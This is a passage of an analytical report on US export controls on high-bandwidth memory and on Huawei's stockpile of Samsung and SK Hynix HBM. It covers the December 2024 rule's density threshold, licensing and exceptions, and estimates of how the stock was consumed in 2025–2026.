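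Samsung's revenue from all types of DRAM was $11.25 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024, up 5.1 percent from the previous quarter, according to TrendForce figures published by TechPowerUp. In December, South Korea's exports of information and communications technology (ICT) to China and Hong Kong were $8.91 billion, up 13.4 percent from a year earlier, according to The Korea Times (2025). A second Korea Times report (2025) puts South Korea's exports of all goods to China that month at $11.8 billion, up 8.6 percent. The table compares the dollar increases with the $1.68 billion.

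| Measure | Total | Increase | $1.68 billion as a multiple of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's DRAM revenue, fourth quarter | $11.25 billion | $0.55 billion on the previous quarter | 3.1 |
| Korean ICT exports to China and Hong Kong, December | $8.91 billion | $1.05 billion on the year | 1.6 |
| All Korean exports to China, December | $11.8 billion | $0.93 billion on the year | 1.8 |

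The sale of 7 million stacks at $15 per GB would have exceeded the whole increase in each case. The sale could still have happened, because sales of other goods may have fallen at the same time. TrendForce reported that Samsung's shipments of older types of ordinary DRAM were shrinking. But Korean exports of displays and mobile phones to China were growing in December, so even less of the increase could have come from memory. At $9 per GB, the sale would have been about $1 billion, nearly all of the increase in ICT exports.

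Korean trade figures are of limited use here because they don't list HBM separately. They count it as multi-chip packages, together with memory for mobile phones, as KED Global's *SK Hynix's HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* explains. Some of the memory may also have reached China through a third country. Hong Kong is an obvious route, but its imports of all goods from South Korea were 13.8 percent lower by volume in December 2024 than a year earlier, according to the Hong Kong government (2025). This is weak evidence against a surge, since a few crates of very valuable chips would hardly affect that measure.

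Samsung's results give mixed evidence of a rush to buy before the deadline. Its HBM revenue in the fourth quarter was 1.9 times that of the third, and TrendForce noted that it began concentrated shipments of HBM only toward the end of the year. Both facts are consistent with a rush. However, Samsung said the revenue was slightly below its expectations, partly because of geopolitical issues. According to My Daily, Kim Jae-june, a vice-president in Samsung's memory business, said the company had supplied more HBM3E to several makers of graphics processors and data-centre customers, and that shipments of HBM3E had overtaken those of HBM3. Much of the growth therefore probably came from customers outside China.

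The size of the HBM market offers a rough check on the larger count of 11.4 million stacks from Samsung. Wang puts the market at $4 billion in 2023. Demand more than tripled in 2024, so at unchanged prices the market would have exceeded $12 billion. ChannelNews gives Samsung a share of about 42 percent, or a little over $5 billion. At $15 per GB, 11.4 million stacks would have cost $2.7 billion, about half of Samsung's HBM revenue and much more than the 20 or 30 percent reported at the time. At $9 per GB, the share falls to about a third, close to the figure from Reuters' source. If the count is right, Chinese buyers probably paid much less than $15 per GB, or Samsung delivered some of the stacks before 2024.

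Samsung's production plans also cast doubt on the figure of 7 million HBM2E stacks sold in December. In January 2024 the company expected its advanced HBM products to make up half of its HBM volume in the first half of the year and 90 percent in the second, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Concall] Samsung Electronics "HBM Sales Volume Sets Record... 4Q Up 3.5x YoY*. If "advanced" meant HBM3 and later, only 10 percent of the volume in the second half would have been left for HBM2E. For 7 million stacks to be 10 percent of the volume, Samsung would have had to sell the equivalent of 70 million stacks in six months. Even at $9 per GB, that comes to about $10 billion, nearly half of its total DRAM revenue for the period. Either Samsung missed its plan by a wide margin, which is possible given its trouble with Nvidia, or it sold far fewer than 7 million stacks of HBM2E in December.

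Making HBM takes months, so Samsung could not have started 7 million stacks (56 million DRAM dies, at eight per stack) after the announcement and delivered them before the end of the year. It must already have had most of the stacks in storage or in production, presumably for Chinese customers who had ordered early. This is plausible after nine months of signals about the controls, but it means the final month could only have affected when the stacks were delivered.

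The fall in South Korea's chip exports to China in early 2025 is weaker evidence of a rush than it first appears, because lower sales of other chips must explain most of it. Exports fell by 22.5 percent in January from a year earlier, to $5.6 billion, and by 31.8 percent in February, to nearly $4 billion. Mobile World Live's *Korea chip sales to China plunge* (2025) reported that the HBM restrictions were the cause. But the January fall was worth about $1.6 billion, the value of 6.8 million stacks at the assumed price. By SemiAnalysis's count, Samsung shipped only 4.4 million stacks in the whole period before December, so HBM cannot have earned South Korea that much in January 2024.

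Samsung's annual sales in China rose by 53.8 percent in 2024, to 64.93 trillion won, and The Korea Times reported that analysts widely attributed the growth to stockpiling of HBM. But 11.4 million stacks of HBM at $15 per GB would account for only about 17 percent of the increase, which was worth about $16 billion. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) credited Chinese consumer subsidies and a recovering memory market instead. Chinese manufacturers were also stocking up on memory chips because they feared new tariffs after Donald Trump's election victory, according to TrendForce's *Samsung & SK Hynix Post Strong 2024 Sales in China* (2025).

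Samsung's own forecast is better evidence of substantial Chinese purchases. In January 2025 it told investors to expect "a temporary constraint on HBM sales" in the first quarter, partly because of the US restrictions, as Fortune's *Samsung's chip division underwhelms in costly AI memory race* (2025) reported. The warning suggests that Chinese customers accounted for a meaningful share of Samsung's HBM sales. Overall, the evidence supports large purchases through 2024, probably with some acceleration at the end. Seven million stacks is more plausible as a total for the fourth quarter than for December alone. Spread over the quarter, it would average about $560 million a month at $15 per GB.

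### How much of the stock was HBM2E

Most of the memory was probably HBM2E, but nobody has published a breakdown by generation. Reuters' sources said that Chinese demand focused on HBM2E, and ChannelNews reported that Samsung was selling HBM2 and HBM2E to China. Wang says Huawei's latest chips use the same two generations. SemiAnalysis does not divide its 13 million stacks by type, but its conversion of that total into a number of 910C chips makes sense only if nearly all the stacks were suitable for the 910C, which uses HBM2E.

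In one sentence of their September SemiAnalysis article, Patel and colleagues describe the rule as a control on anything more advanced than HBM2E. If that were correct, buyers of HBM2E would have faced no deadline, and the 7 million stacks in December would presumably have been HBM3 or newer. But CSIS concluded that the rule also covered HBM2E and left only HBM2 available for some uses, so the article's description is probably a mistake.

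There is very little evidence that Chinese firms stockpiled HBM3 as a separate component. Some may have bought it from Samsung, which was making HBM3 in 2024, when the rule did not yet prevent its sale to China. None of these accounts gives a quantity, a buyer or a price. HBM3 did enter China inside finished Nvidia H20 processors, which were designed to comply with the earlier US controls.

### Stocks of dies and chipmaking tools

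Huawei also needed logic dies to go with the memory, and it obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. It got around the 2020 restriction on TSMC by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. Because the ban was already in force, the scheme depended on hiding the real customer and had little to do with advance notice. In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China.

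Huawei's estimated stockpiles of logic dies and HBM were roughly in the proportion the 910C requires. Each 910C uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million chips and require 11.6 million stacks. Huawei may have bought memory to match the dies it already had. But both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so the match does not confirm either of them.

Purchases of chipmaking tools are a closer parallel to those of memory, because the buyers also took advantage of a known delay. When the United States restricts a type of equipment, Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later or not at all. Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese companies place rush orders for years' worth of machines in the interval, and how Japanese suppliers earn higher margins on them. CXMT expected the US government to put it on the Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled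 tools in advance. The government never listed it, and according to an analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite, CXMT probably has enough tools to keep making HBM through 2026 or 2027.

Huawei had similarly stockpiled several years' supply of critical American chips before the United States tightened its restrictions on the company in 2020. A stockpile of chips or memory shrinks as the buyer uses it, but chipmaking machines can keep producing for many years, and Chinese engineers can study them to build their own.

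## What the December 2024 rule covers and what it leaves out

The December 2024 rule, which ended direct sales of HBM to China, covers every generation then in production, including the HBM2E that probably made up most of the stockpile. It applies only to HBM sold separately. HBM already joined to a processor falls under the rules for AI chips. An exception lets some buyers, including Chinese chip designers, obtain HBM2 for less powerful products.

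BIS published its reasons with the rule. China's own AI chips relied on imported memory, so BIS expected that restricting those imports would slow Chinese efforts to make such chips at home.

### The density threshold

Entry 3A090.c on the control list covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density greater than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The calculation is a single division:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in square millimetres

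The area is the stack's footprint, so adding layers does not change it. For a stack sold inside a package, the exporter must use the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the package. Storage capacity does not affect the calculation.

The rule limits a stack's bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth divided by its area. Memory makers could have designed around a simpler limit on the bandwidth of each stack. Suppose that limit had been 300 GB/s. SK hynix's HBM2E, at 460.8 GB/s, would have exceeded it, but a stack with half the area and half the data lines would have delivered 230.4 GB/s and needed no licence. A chip designer could have put two of these in the space of one and lost no bandwidth. Halving both bandwidth and area leaves the density unchanged, and BIS said it chose this measure so that the control would still apply if a chip used more, smaller stacks "at little additional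 cost".

A manufacturer could also evade a density limit by using a larger package, which lowers the calculated density. The same HBM2E stack would fall below the threshold in a package of more than about 230 square millimetres. This would be a poor trade-off for a chip designer, because the empty part of the package would take up space beside the processor that another stack could use.

The control covers any DRAM above the threshold, whatever its maker calls it and whether or not it follows JEDEC's standards for HBM. A custom design with an unusual number of data lines therefore also needs a licence.

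Ordinary memory is far below the limit. The DDR module in the earlier comparison has a bandwidth of 28.8 GB/s, so it would exceed the limit only if it were smaller than 14.4 square millimetres, or less than 4 millimetres on each side. A real module is many times larger. BIS could therefore set the threshold low enough to include old HBM without restricting the memory in laptops and phones.

### Density by generation

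The table uses typical stack areas of 92 square millimetres for HBM2, 110 for HBM2E, and 121 for HBM3 and HBM3E. Individual products may differ a little. The last two columns show the area at which a stack's density would fall to 2, the rule's threshold, or to 3.3, the upper limit of the exception for older memory.

Most of the bandwidths are those given earlier for each generation. The figure for the faster HBM2 reflects an update to JEDEC's standard that raised the maximum to 307 GB/s, according to the announcement quoted by TweakTown. AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* gives HBM3E's speed as up to 9.2 gigabits per second per line, or about 1,178 GB/s over 1,024 lines.

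| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Assumed area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area at a density of 2 (mm²) | Area at a density of 3.3 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | 128 | 78 |
| HBM2, faster version | 307 | 92 | 3.34 | 154 | 93 |
| HBM2E, 3.2 gigabits per line | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | 205 | 124 |
| HBM2E, 3.6 gigabits per line | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | 230 | 140 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | 410 | 248 |
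| HBM3E | 1,178 | 121 | 9.7 | 589 | 357 |

All six are above 2, which supports BIS's statement when it published the rule that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. HBM2 has the smallest margin, about 39 percent. An HBM2 stack of the assumed size would avoid the control only if its bandwidth were 184 GB/s or less, or about 1.4 gigabits per second per line, compared with 2 in the original standard. A maker could in principle sell a version that slow. For HBM2E and everything newer, no plausible error in the assumed sizes would change the result.

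The control has no upper limit, so it covers newer generations automatically. An HBM4 stack with the standard bandwidth of 2 TB/s would have to measure 1,000 square millimetres to avoid it, which is more than the largest logic die manufacturers can make.

The calculation also confirms that SemiAnalysis was wrong to describe the rule as controlling only memory more advanced than HBM2E. Even the lower of the two HBM2E figures is almost twice the threshold.

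### Who needs a licence

A seller needs a licence to send loose HBM to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the US government's list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement also covers the software and technology for the memory, and BIS applies it to transfers within those countries. A Chinese trading firm that still held HBM at the end of 2024 would therefore have needed a licence to resell it to another company in China, although the US government has few ways of detecting such a sale. A company that already owned its memory could keep building it into chips.

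BIS applies a presumption of approval to licence applications when neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. An American or South Korean company with a plant in China can therefore expect a licence for deliveries there. BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications for all other deliveries to Macau and D:5 countries.

A seller needs a licence to supply HBM to any foreign branch or subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, and BIS reviews these applications under the policy it already used for AI chips. This requirement applies only when the seller has "knowledge" of who the memory is for, whereas deliveries to China require a licence whether or not the seller knows the final customer. Sales through third countries are therefore the weaker part of the rule, and shell companies can exploit this weakness as they exploited the Entity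 List.

| Buyer | Place of delivery | Licence needed? | Treatment of the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Plant owned by a US or South Korean company | China | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Malaysia | Yes, if the seller knows about the parent | Same policy as for AI chips |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | No, unless another restriction applies | None |

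Fewer destinations require a licence for HBM than for advanced AI chips. Sellers of the chips also need a licence for countries in two other groups, D:1 and D:4. HBM sellers can generally ship loose HBM to those countries without one, unless the country is also in D:5 or the buyer is subject to other restrictions. BIS aimed this control at the countries it did not want building AI chips with imported memory.

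The list can also change without an amendment to 3A090.c. After the State Department ended the arms embargo on Cambodia, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed the country from D:5 on 3 February 2026. From that day a Cambodian company could generally buy HBM without a licence, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Cambodia still could not.

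The rule leaves out deemed exports, in which a company in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign employee. The law treats this as sending the technology to the employee's home country. Micron therefore does not need a licence under this provision to let a Chinese engineer in Idaho work on HBM designs, though it would need one to send the same designs to China.

### How the rule reaches Samsung and SK Hynix

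BIS placed 3A090.c under an existing foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which had already given it authority over foreign-made AI chips.

A product made abroad can fall under this rule if it is the direct result of certain American technology or software, such as a design program, or if it comes from a factory where essential equipment is the direct result of American technology. A machine that a company builds in Singapore from American designs counts as such equipment. This second test is hard for Samsung and SK Hynix to avoid. BIS reported that, according to its supply-chain data, certain types of tools made in the United States or derived from American technology were widespread in chip factories.

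Memory that meets one of these tests falls under US jurisdiction but does not necessarily need a licence. Samsung can ship HBM from South Korea to Taiwan for use in an Nvidia processor without a licence from BIS. It does need one to ship the same stack to China, because the stack's density is above 2 and China is in Country Group D:5.

BIS was stricter with US allies on HBM than on chipmaking equipment, which it covered in the same document. The equipment controls exempt certain foreign-made machines when the exporter is in a listed country or in one that has adopted equivalent controls. The HBM licence requirement has no such exemption, so even if South Korea adopted an identical rule, Samsung would need a US licence as well as a Korean one.

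### The exception for less advanced HBM

BIS created License Exception HBM for some of the oldest memory. A licence exception lets a seller export a controlled item without applying for a licence if the sale meets fixed conditions. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, a government notice to exporters, describes License Exception HBM as available for "certain less advanced HBM units".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires the memory to have a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. Ordinary HBM2 qualifies, at about 2.8, but HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E do not. The faster version of HBM2 runs at 307 GB/s and falls almost exactly on the limit. Its density is just over 3.3 if the stack measures 92 square millimetres and just under if it measures 94. The update that introduced this speed also added a larger footprint to the standard,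 so one product might qualify when another with the same bandwidth does not.

Since the test is bandwidth density, a seller could also make HBM2E eligible by slowing it down. A stack of 110 square millimetres would qualify at any bandwidth below 363 GB/s, about 11 percent less than the slower HBM2E in the table. The other conditions make this much less useful by limiting what the buyer can do with the memory.

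To use the exception, the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in one of a group of friendly countries that includes South Korea, and it cannot have a Chinese parent. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly. That company can be Chinese if no other restriction bars it, but Huawei is excluded because it is on the Entity List. BIS does not allow sales to distributors under the exception, and it allows other intermediaries only if the packaging company has hired them for freight or customs clearance. These conditions address the practice described earlier, in which Samsung's Chinese customers allegedly passed memory on to Huawei.

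The exporter must then send the stacks straight to the packaging site, the factory that joins them to a processor. Nearly every legitimate buyer needs a packaging company, as Micron explains for its HBM2E, so the seller can count the stacks at this step.

The next step depends on who owns the packaging site. A packaging company from the United States or a friendly country must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer. Any other owner, such as a Chinese packaging company, must return the finished chips to the exporter, which forwards them to the customer only after checking that they contain as many stacks as it sent out. Whoever owns the site, the packaging may not take place at a facility in China that also makes advanced chips.

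An exporter can keep delivering despite a small shortfall. If it sends 10,000 stacks to a site of the second kind and the returned chips contain 9,950, the difference is half a percent and the exporter does not have to report it. If more than 100 stacks, or 1 percent, are missing, the exporter must suspend deliveries to that designer and packaging site until it can explain the loss. If it cannot, it must report the loss to BIS within 60 days of discovering it, including the names involved and the quantities sent and returned. When BIS wrote the rule, it expected about ten such reports a year.

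The exception's most important condition is that the finished product's processor must generally stay below the performance thresholds for controlled AI chips. A Chinese designer could use the exception to put HBM2 into a modest processor, but not to make a rival to Nvidia's H100. The exception therefore leaves the control in place for the companies that BIS was most concerned about. But it requires BIS to rely on records kept by exporters and packaging companies, and BIS sees most of those records only if it asks for them.

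### Memory already joined to a processor

Entry 3A090.c does not cover a co-packaged chip that contains both HBM and logic if its "dominant function" is processing. For example, it does not cover an Nvidia processor with six stacks of HBM3, but each stack would need a licence if exported without the processor.

An exporter might try to abuse this exclusion by claiming that an HBM stack is a chip with logic in it, since every stack sits on a small logic die that controls the memory and carries signals in and out. The technical note to the entry therefore states that 3A090.c includes HBM permanently attached to a logic die that serves as a control interface. For products whose logic does more than that, BIS's explanation of the note gives no numerical test, such as operations per second or share of the silicon, for when processing becomes the dominant function.

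BIS made the exclusion because it was mainly concerned about HBM sold separately, which China could use in its own AI chips. Once the memory is part of another product, BIS considered the controls on that product "sufficient". It applied the same reasoning to the other licence exceptions. One of these, Notified Advanced Computing, lets sellers ship certain less powerful AI chips to China. BIS barred HBM sold separately from this exception because buyers might divert it into more advanced products, but chips that qualify remain eligible even if they contain HBM.

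This reasoning has a weakness, because the controls on finished AI chips rely mainly on two measures that don't depend on the amount or speed of a chip's memory. Total Processing Performance measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, and performance density relates that figure to the area of the silicon. A designer can stay under both limits by making the processor slower and still surround it with as much HBM as the package will hold.

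A chip with limited arithmetic performance but high memory bandwidth would be a poor choice for training a large model but a good one for generating text, which depends mostly on bandwidth. BIS wrote that HBM was critical to both training and inference, yet it controlled HBM inside a chip only through limits on the chip's arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H20, which uses HBM3, was already such a chip. After the ban on loose HBM stacks, these chips became one of the ways newer memory could still enter China legally.

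### The temporary licence that disappeared early

Foreign companies also assemble and test electronics in China for customers elsewhere. To avoid disrupting this work and give companies time to adjust to the new controls, BIS added HBM to a temporary general licence, which eligible companies can use without applying. The licence was part of General Order No. 4 in the export regulations and was due to expire for HBM on 31 December 2026. In its explanation, BIS described the licence as valid for one year, although the expiry date was more than two years away.

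The company receiving the memory could be in China but not headquartered there, and it could only do work such as assembly, inspection, testing and distribution. The final user could not be a Chinese company or be located in China or certain other countries. For example, an American firm could send stacks to its own plant in China for testing and then ship them to a customer in the United States.

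BIS was less strict about HBM built into products that were not themselves controlled. Customers in any country, including China, could use these products. The agency explained that some HBM ends up in consumer electronics that would not otherwise be a concern for advanced AI.

The wording of the temporary licence was flawed from the start. It lifted only the licence requirements in the paragraph of the regulations on AI chips, but BIS had expressly removed HBM from that paragraph and put its licence requirement in another. Read literally, the temporary licence therefore did not lift the requirement for HBM. BIS clearly meant the licence to cover HBM, since it described at length how that would work. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, a law firm's analysis, also treated HBM as covered and gave 31 December 2026 as the expiry date.

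The licence did not last that long in the published regulations. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, a copy of the regulations checked on 22 May 2026, has only the word "Reserved" where General Order No. 4 used to be. Its amendment history lists no changes from 2026, so BIS had not restored or extended the licence there by that date.

The cause seems to be an older deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) temporarily changed this part of the regulations, from 17 November 2023 to 1 January 2026. The December 2024 rule rewrote the temporary licence paragraphs and gave them later expiry dates, but the older deadline apparently still applied to the whole order. According to eCFR's *Recent Changes* (2026), which logs changes to the government's online code of regulations, the 2023 provisions expired on 1 January 2026.

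BIS may not have meant to end the HBM licence a year early. The paragraphs for AI chips were due to lapse on 31 December 2025, and those for HBM and certain chipmaking equipment a year later, but all of them disappeared together. General Order No. 6, in the same supplement, still refers to a list of products in the missing text. BIS would probably have corrected that reference if it had removed the text deliberately.

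An exporter that relied on the original date during 2026 was taking a legal risk. The practical harm was probably small, because most companies that could use the temporary licence are ones whose applications BIS presumes it will approve, though they now have to apply and wait before shipping. Losing the temporary licence also affects License Exception HBM, which allowed packaging companies from friendly countries to make chips above the performance thresholds only if the temporary licence covered the work.

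### Amendments since December 2024

BIS changed the rules around HBM several times in the following sixteen months, but none of the changes appears to have altered the threshold in 3A090.c. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) revised the neighbouring entry for the most powerful AI chips, 3A090.a, and gave the public more time to comment on the December rule. A month later it corrected the entry for 3A090 in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

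Under the January 2025 changes, certain chips are presumed to fall under 3A090.a unless the seller can show otherwise, for example by showing that an approved company designed or packaged them. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a deadline in these provisions from 13 April to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply for approval as chip designers. The new date is also the original deadline for the temporary HBM licence, but the change concerns logic chips and does not extend that licence.

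The change that could most affect HBM supply came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) altered how the agency reviews applications to export certain semiconductors. It amended the sections on licensing policy but not the control list, so HBM stacks exported on their own remained subject to the same threshold. But because HBM inside a processor is subject to the processor's rules, every licence that BIS grants for an AI chip also allows the export of the memory packaged with it.

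## How the stockpile was used up in 2025 and 2026

The December 2024 rule cut off new deliveries, but Huawei could keep building AI chips with the memory it already had. It put most of that memory into the Ascend 910C. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, Huawei had used almost three quarters of its stock by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected the rest to run out during 2026. By then, Huawei was introducing chips that were incompatible with the old memory.

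Huawei does not publish its inventory, so analysts estimate how much memory is left by subtracting the amount in finished chips from the amount purchased. Both numbers are uncertain. The type of memory is better established because engineers have taken the chips apart.

### What engineers found inside the 910C

TechInsights, an Ottawa research firm that dismantles electronic products to identify their components, announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C (TechInsights, 2025). Bloomberg published the main findings on 3 October in *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The engineers had examined several samples and found logic dies from TSMC and older-generation HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, a forum post that reproduces more of the article, the memory was HBM2E and the two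 makers' stacks were in different samples.

*Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* (Particle.news) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix both said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the US controls of 2020. A year after those statements, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies said they complied with export rules, and that SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

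These replies are compatible with the teardown. A supplier could be telling the truth about its own sales if other Chinese customers passed its HBM2E on to Huawei, as Samsung's customers allegedly did.

The teardown is good evidence that Huawei built at least some 910Cs with foreign HBM2E. But nobody can tell from a few samples how many of the chips used it, or when Huawei obtained the stacks, since HBM2E smuggled in after the ban would look the same. Grunewald and Akula say Huawei relied mainly on memory stockpiled from Samsung and to a lesser extent on SK Hynix memory.

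### Epoch AI's accounting

Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate of 13 million stacks. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB and that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei. It estimates that Huawei made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with 128 GB each in late 2024 and 2025, and subtracts the memory those chips needed.

Epoch AI also assumes that one package in five fails (a packaging yield of 80 percent) and counts the memory in those packages as lost. Each working 910C therefore uses up 160 GB of memory (128 ÷ 0.8), or ten stacks, although it contains only eight.

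| Step | Calculation | Memory (million GB) | Stacks (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stockpiled memory | 13 million × 16 GB | 208 | 13 |
| Huawei's share | 80 percent of 208 | 166.4 | 10.4 |
| Used for 910Bs | 300,000 × 64 GB ÷ 0.8 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Used for 910Cs | 610,000 × 128 GB ÷ 0.8 | 97.6 | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 166.4 − 24 − 97.6 | 44.8 | 2.8 |

At 160 GB per chip, the remaining 44.8 million GB would supply 280,000 more 910Cs.

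Epoch AI raises this number to 430,000 because it believes that Huawei also received smuggled HBM in 2025. In its model, Huawei used the smuggled memory in that year's 910Cs, which saved enough of the old stock for another 150,000 chips in 2026. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It also assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, but TechInsights found HBM2E in the 910C. If Huawei could not use the newer memory in that chip, the smuggling would not have saved any of the old stock, and the figure would go back to 280,000.

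### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The whole calculation fits in one line:

further 910Cs = stacks × Huawei's share × packaging yield ÷ 8 − 760,000

The 760,000 represents the chips Huawei had already made. It is the sum of the 610,000 910Cs and half of the 300,000 910Bs, since a 910B has half as much memory as a 910C. Each row of the table after the first changes one of the assumptions.

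| Assumption | Stacks (million) | Huawei's share | Packaging yield | Further 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 13 | 80% | 80% | 280,000 |
| Huawei obtained all the stacks | 13 | 100% | 80% | 540,000 |
| Huawei obtained fewer | 13 | 70% | 80% | 150,000 |
| Huawei obtained fewer still | 13 | 60% | 80% | 20,000 |
| Only Samsung's stacks existed | 11.4 | 80% | 80% | 152,000 |
| A smaller stockpile | 10 | 80% | 80% | 40,000 |
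| No purchases in December 2024 | 6 | 80% | 80% | 280,000 too few |
| Better packaging | 13 | 80% | 90% | 410,000 |
| Worse packaging | 13 | 80% | 70% | 150,000 |

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either changes it a lot. If the stockpile was 10 percent smaller than SemiAnalysis estimated, the remainder would be enough for 37 percent fewer 910Cs. If the stockpile was below 9.5 million stacks, Huawei had nothing left at the start of 2026.

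Without the doubtful 7 million stacks, as in the row with no purchases in December 2024, Huawei would have run out of memory before it finished the chips Epoch AI estimates it made. Either Chinese firms bought more than 6 million stacks, or Huawei made fewer chips than analysts believe, or it had another large source of memory. The production estimates therefore give some support to a large stockpile, though they too come from analysts rather than Huawei's accounts.

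Huawei's statements support a much lower minimum. The company claims that 1,000 or more large 910C systems are in operation. If each has 384 chips, like the CloudMatrix 384, together they contain at least 384,000 chips and 3.1 million stacks. At an 80 percent yield, Huawei would have used 3.8 million stacks to make them. The total must be higher, because this doesn't count 910Cs in smaller servers or any 910Bs, but Huawei's claim is not enough to determine whether it was 5 million or 13 million.

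### The forecast that foreign memory would run out in 2025

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. Unless Huawei obtained more memory from abroad, they expected it to make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026, and fewer than it made in 2025. Epoch AI started from the same 13 million stacks but concluded that Huawei still had 2.8 million at the start of 2026.

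Most of the difference could come from how chips made in 2024 are counted. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, on top of the 507,000 made in 2024, which were mostly 910Bs. If all the chips other than the 910Cs were 910Bs with four stacks each, the two years' chips contained 7.9 million stacks. At an 80 percent yield, Huawei would have used 9.8 million stacks to make them. That is nearly all of the 10.4 million that Epoch AI assigns to Huawei, leaving enough for only about 58,000 more 910Cs.

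Epoch AI, by contrast, subtracts only the chips from late 2024 and 2025. This is the right method if all 13 million stacks were still in storage near the end of 2024. But if the number includes everything Chinese firms bought over a longer period, some stacks had already gone into earlier chips, and the September 2025 forecast looks much more reasonable. Patel and colleagues wrote that China had "procured" the stacks, which could mean either.

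Huawei's reported plans suggest that it expected to have memory after 2025. According to Particle.news, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting, Huawei aimed to double its output of the 910C to about 600,000 in 2026. That many chips would need 4.8 million stacks, or 6 million allowing for packaging losses. The plan also implies that Huawei made only about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate.

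Lower output in 2025 would have left more memory for 2026. If Huawei made 300,000 910Cs in 2025 rather than Epoch AI's 610,000, the formula gives 590,000 further chips, almost exactly the reported plan. Both sets of figures total about 900,000 910Cs, so they may differ mainly in when Huawei made them. The match could also be a coincidence, since the plan is a target rather than a record of output, and Huawei may have counted on other memory to meet it.

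Chinese firms apparently still had some foreign memory in late November 2026. World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠*, drawing on Bloomberg, described China's stock of foreign HBM as gradually shrinking. It did not give the number of stacks or distinguish the old HBM2E from newer memory that had arrived since the ban. The forecast that the stock would be gone by the end of 2025 was therefore probably at least several months too early. It is still uncertain whether Huawei used up its HBM2E during 2026, as Epoch AI expected.

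Patel and colleagues were more accurate about the effect of the shortage, which they predicted would reduce production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, but that half of the 2026 chips do not use HBM. The other 750,000 would be slightly fewer than in 2025, if all of that year's chips used HBM. The forecast had dismissed slower types of memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models on a large scale, but Huawei used them in a chip designed for the part of the work that needs the least bandwidth.

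### What Huawei built in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from the number of chips each source of memory could supply. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's arithmetic speed relative to one Nvidia H100. At the 16-bit speeds compared earlier, a 910C counts as 0.79 (781 ÷ 989). The 950PR and 950DT share the same logic dies, and each performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so each counts as 0.51.

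| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory | Share of units | H100-equivalents | Share of computing output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 50% | 379,000 | 43% |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM2E, including what smuggled memory saved in 2025 | 29% | 340,000 | 39% |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese-made HBM for 240,000 and smuggled HBM for 80,000 | 21% | 162,000 | 18% |
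| Total | 1,500,000 | | 100% | about 880,000 | 100% |

The stockpile accounts for 29 percent of the chips and 39 percent of the computing output. Without the 150,000 chips that depend on the smuggling estimate, it would still supply 280,000 of the 1.5 million chips in the table and about a quarter of the computing output. Two years after the ban, the stockpile was still Huawei's largest source of HBM. Chinese production was only beginning, and at the end of 2025 CXMT was using only 5,000 of its roughly 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026).

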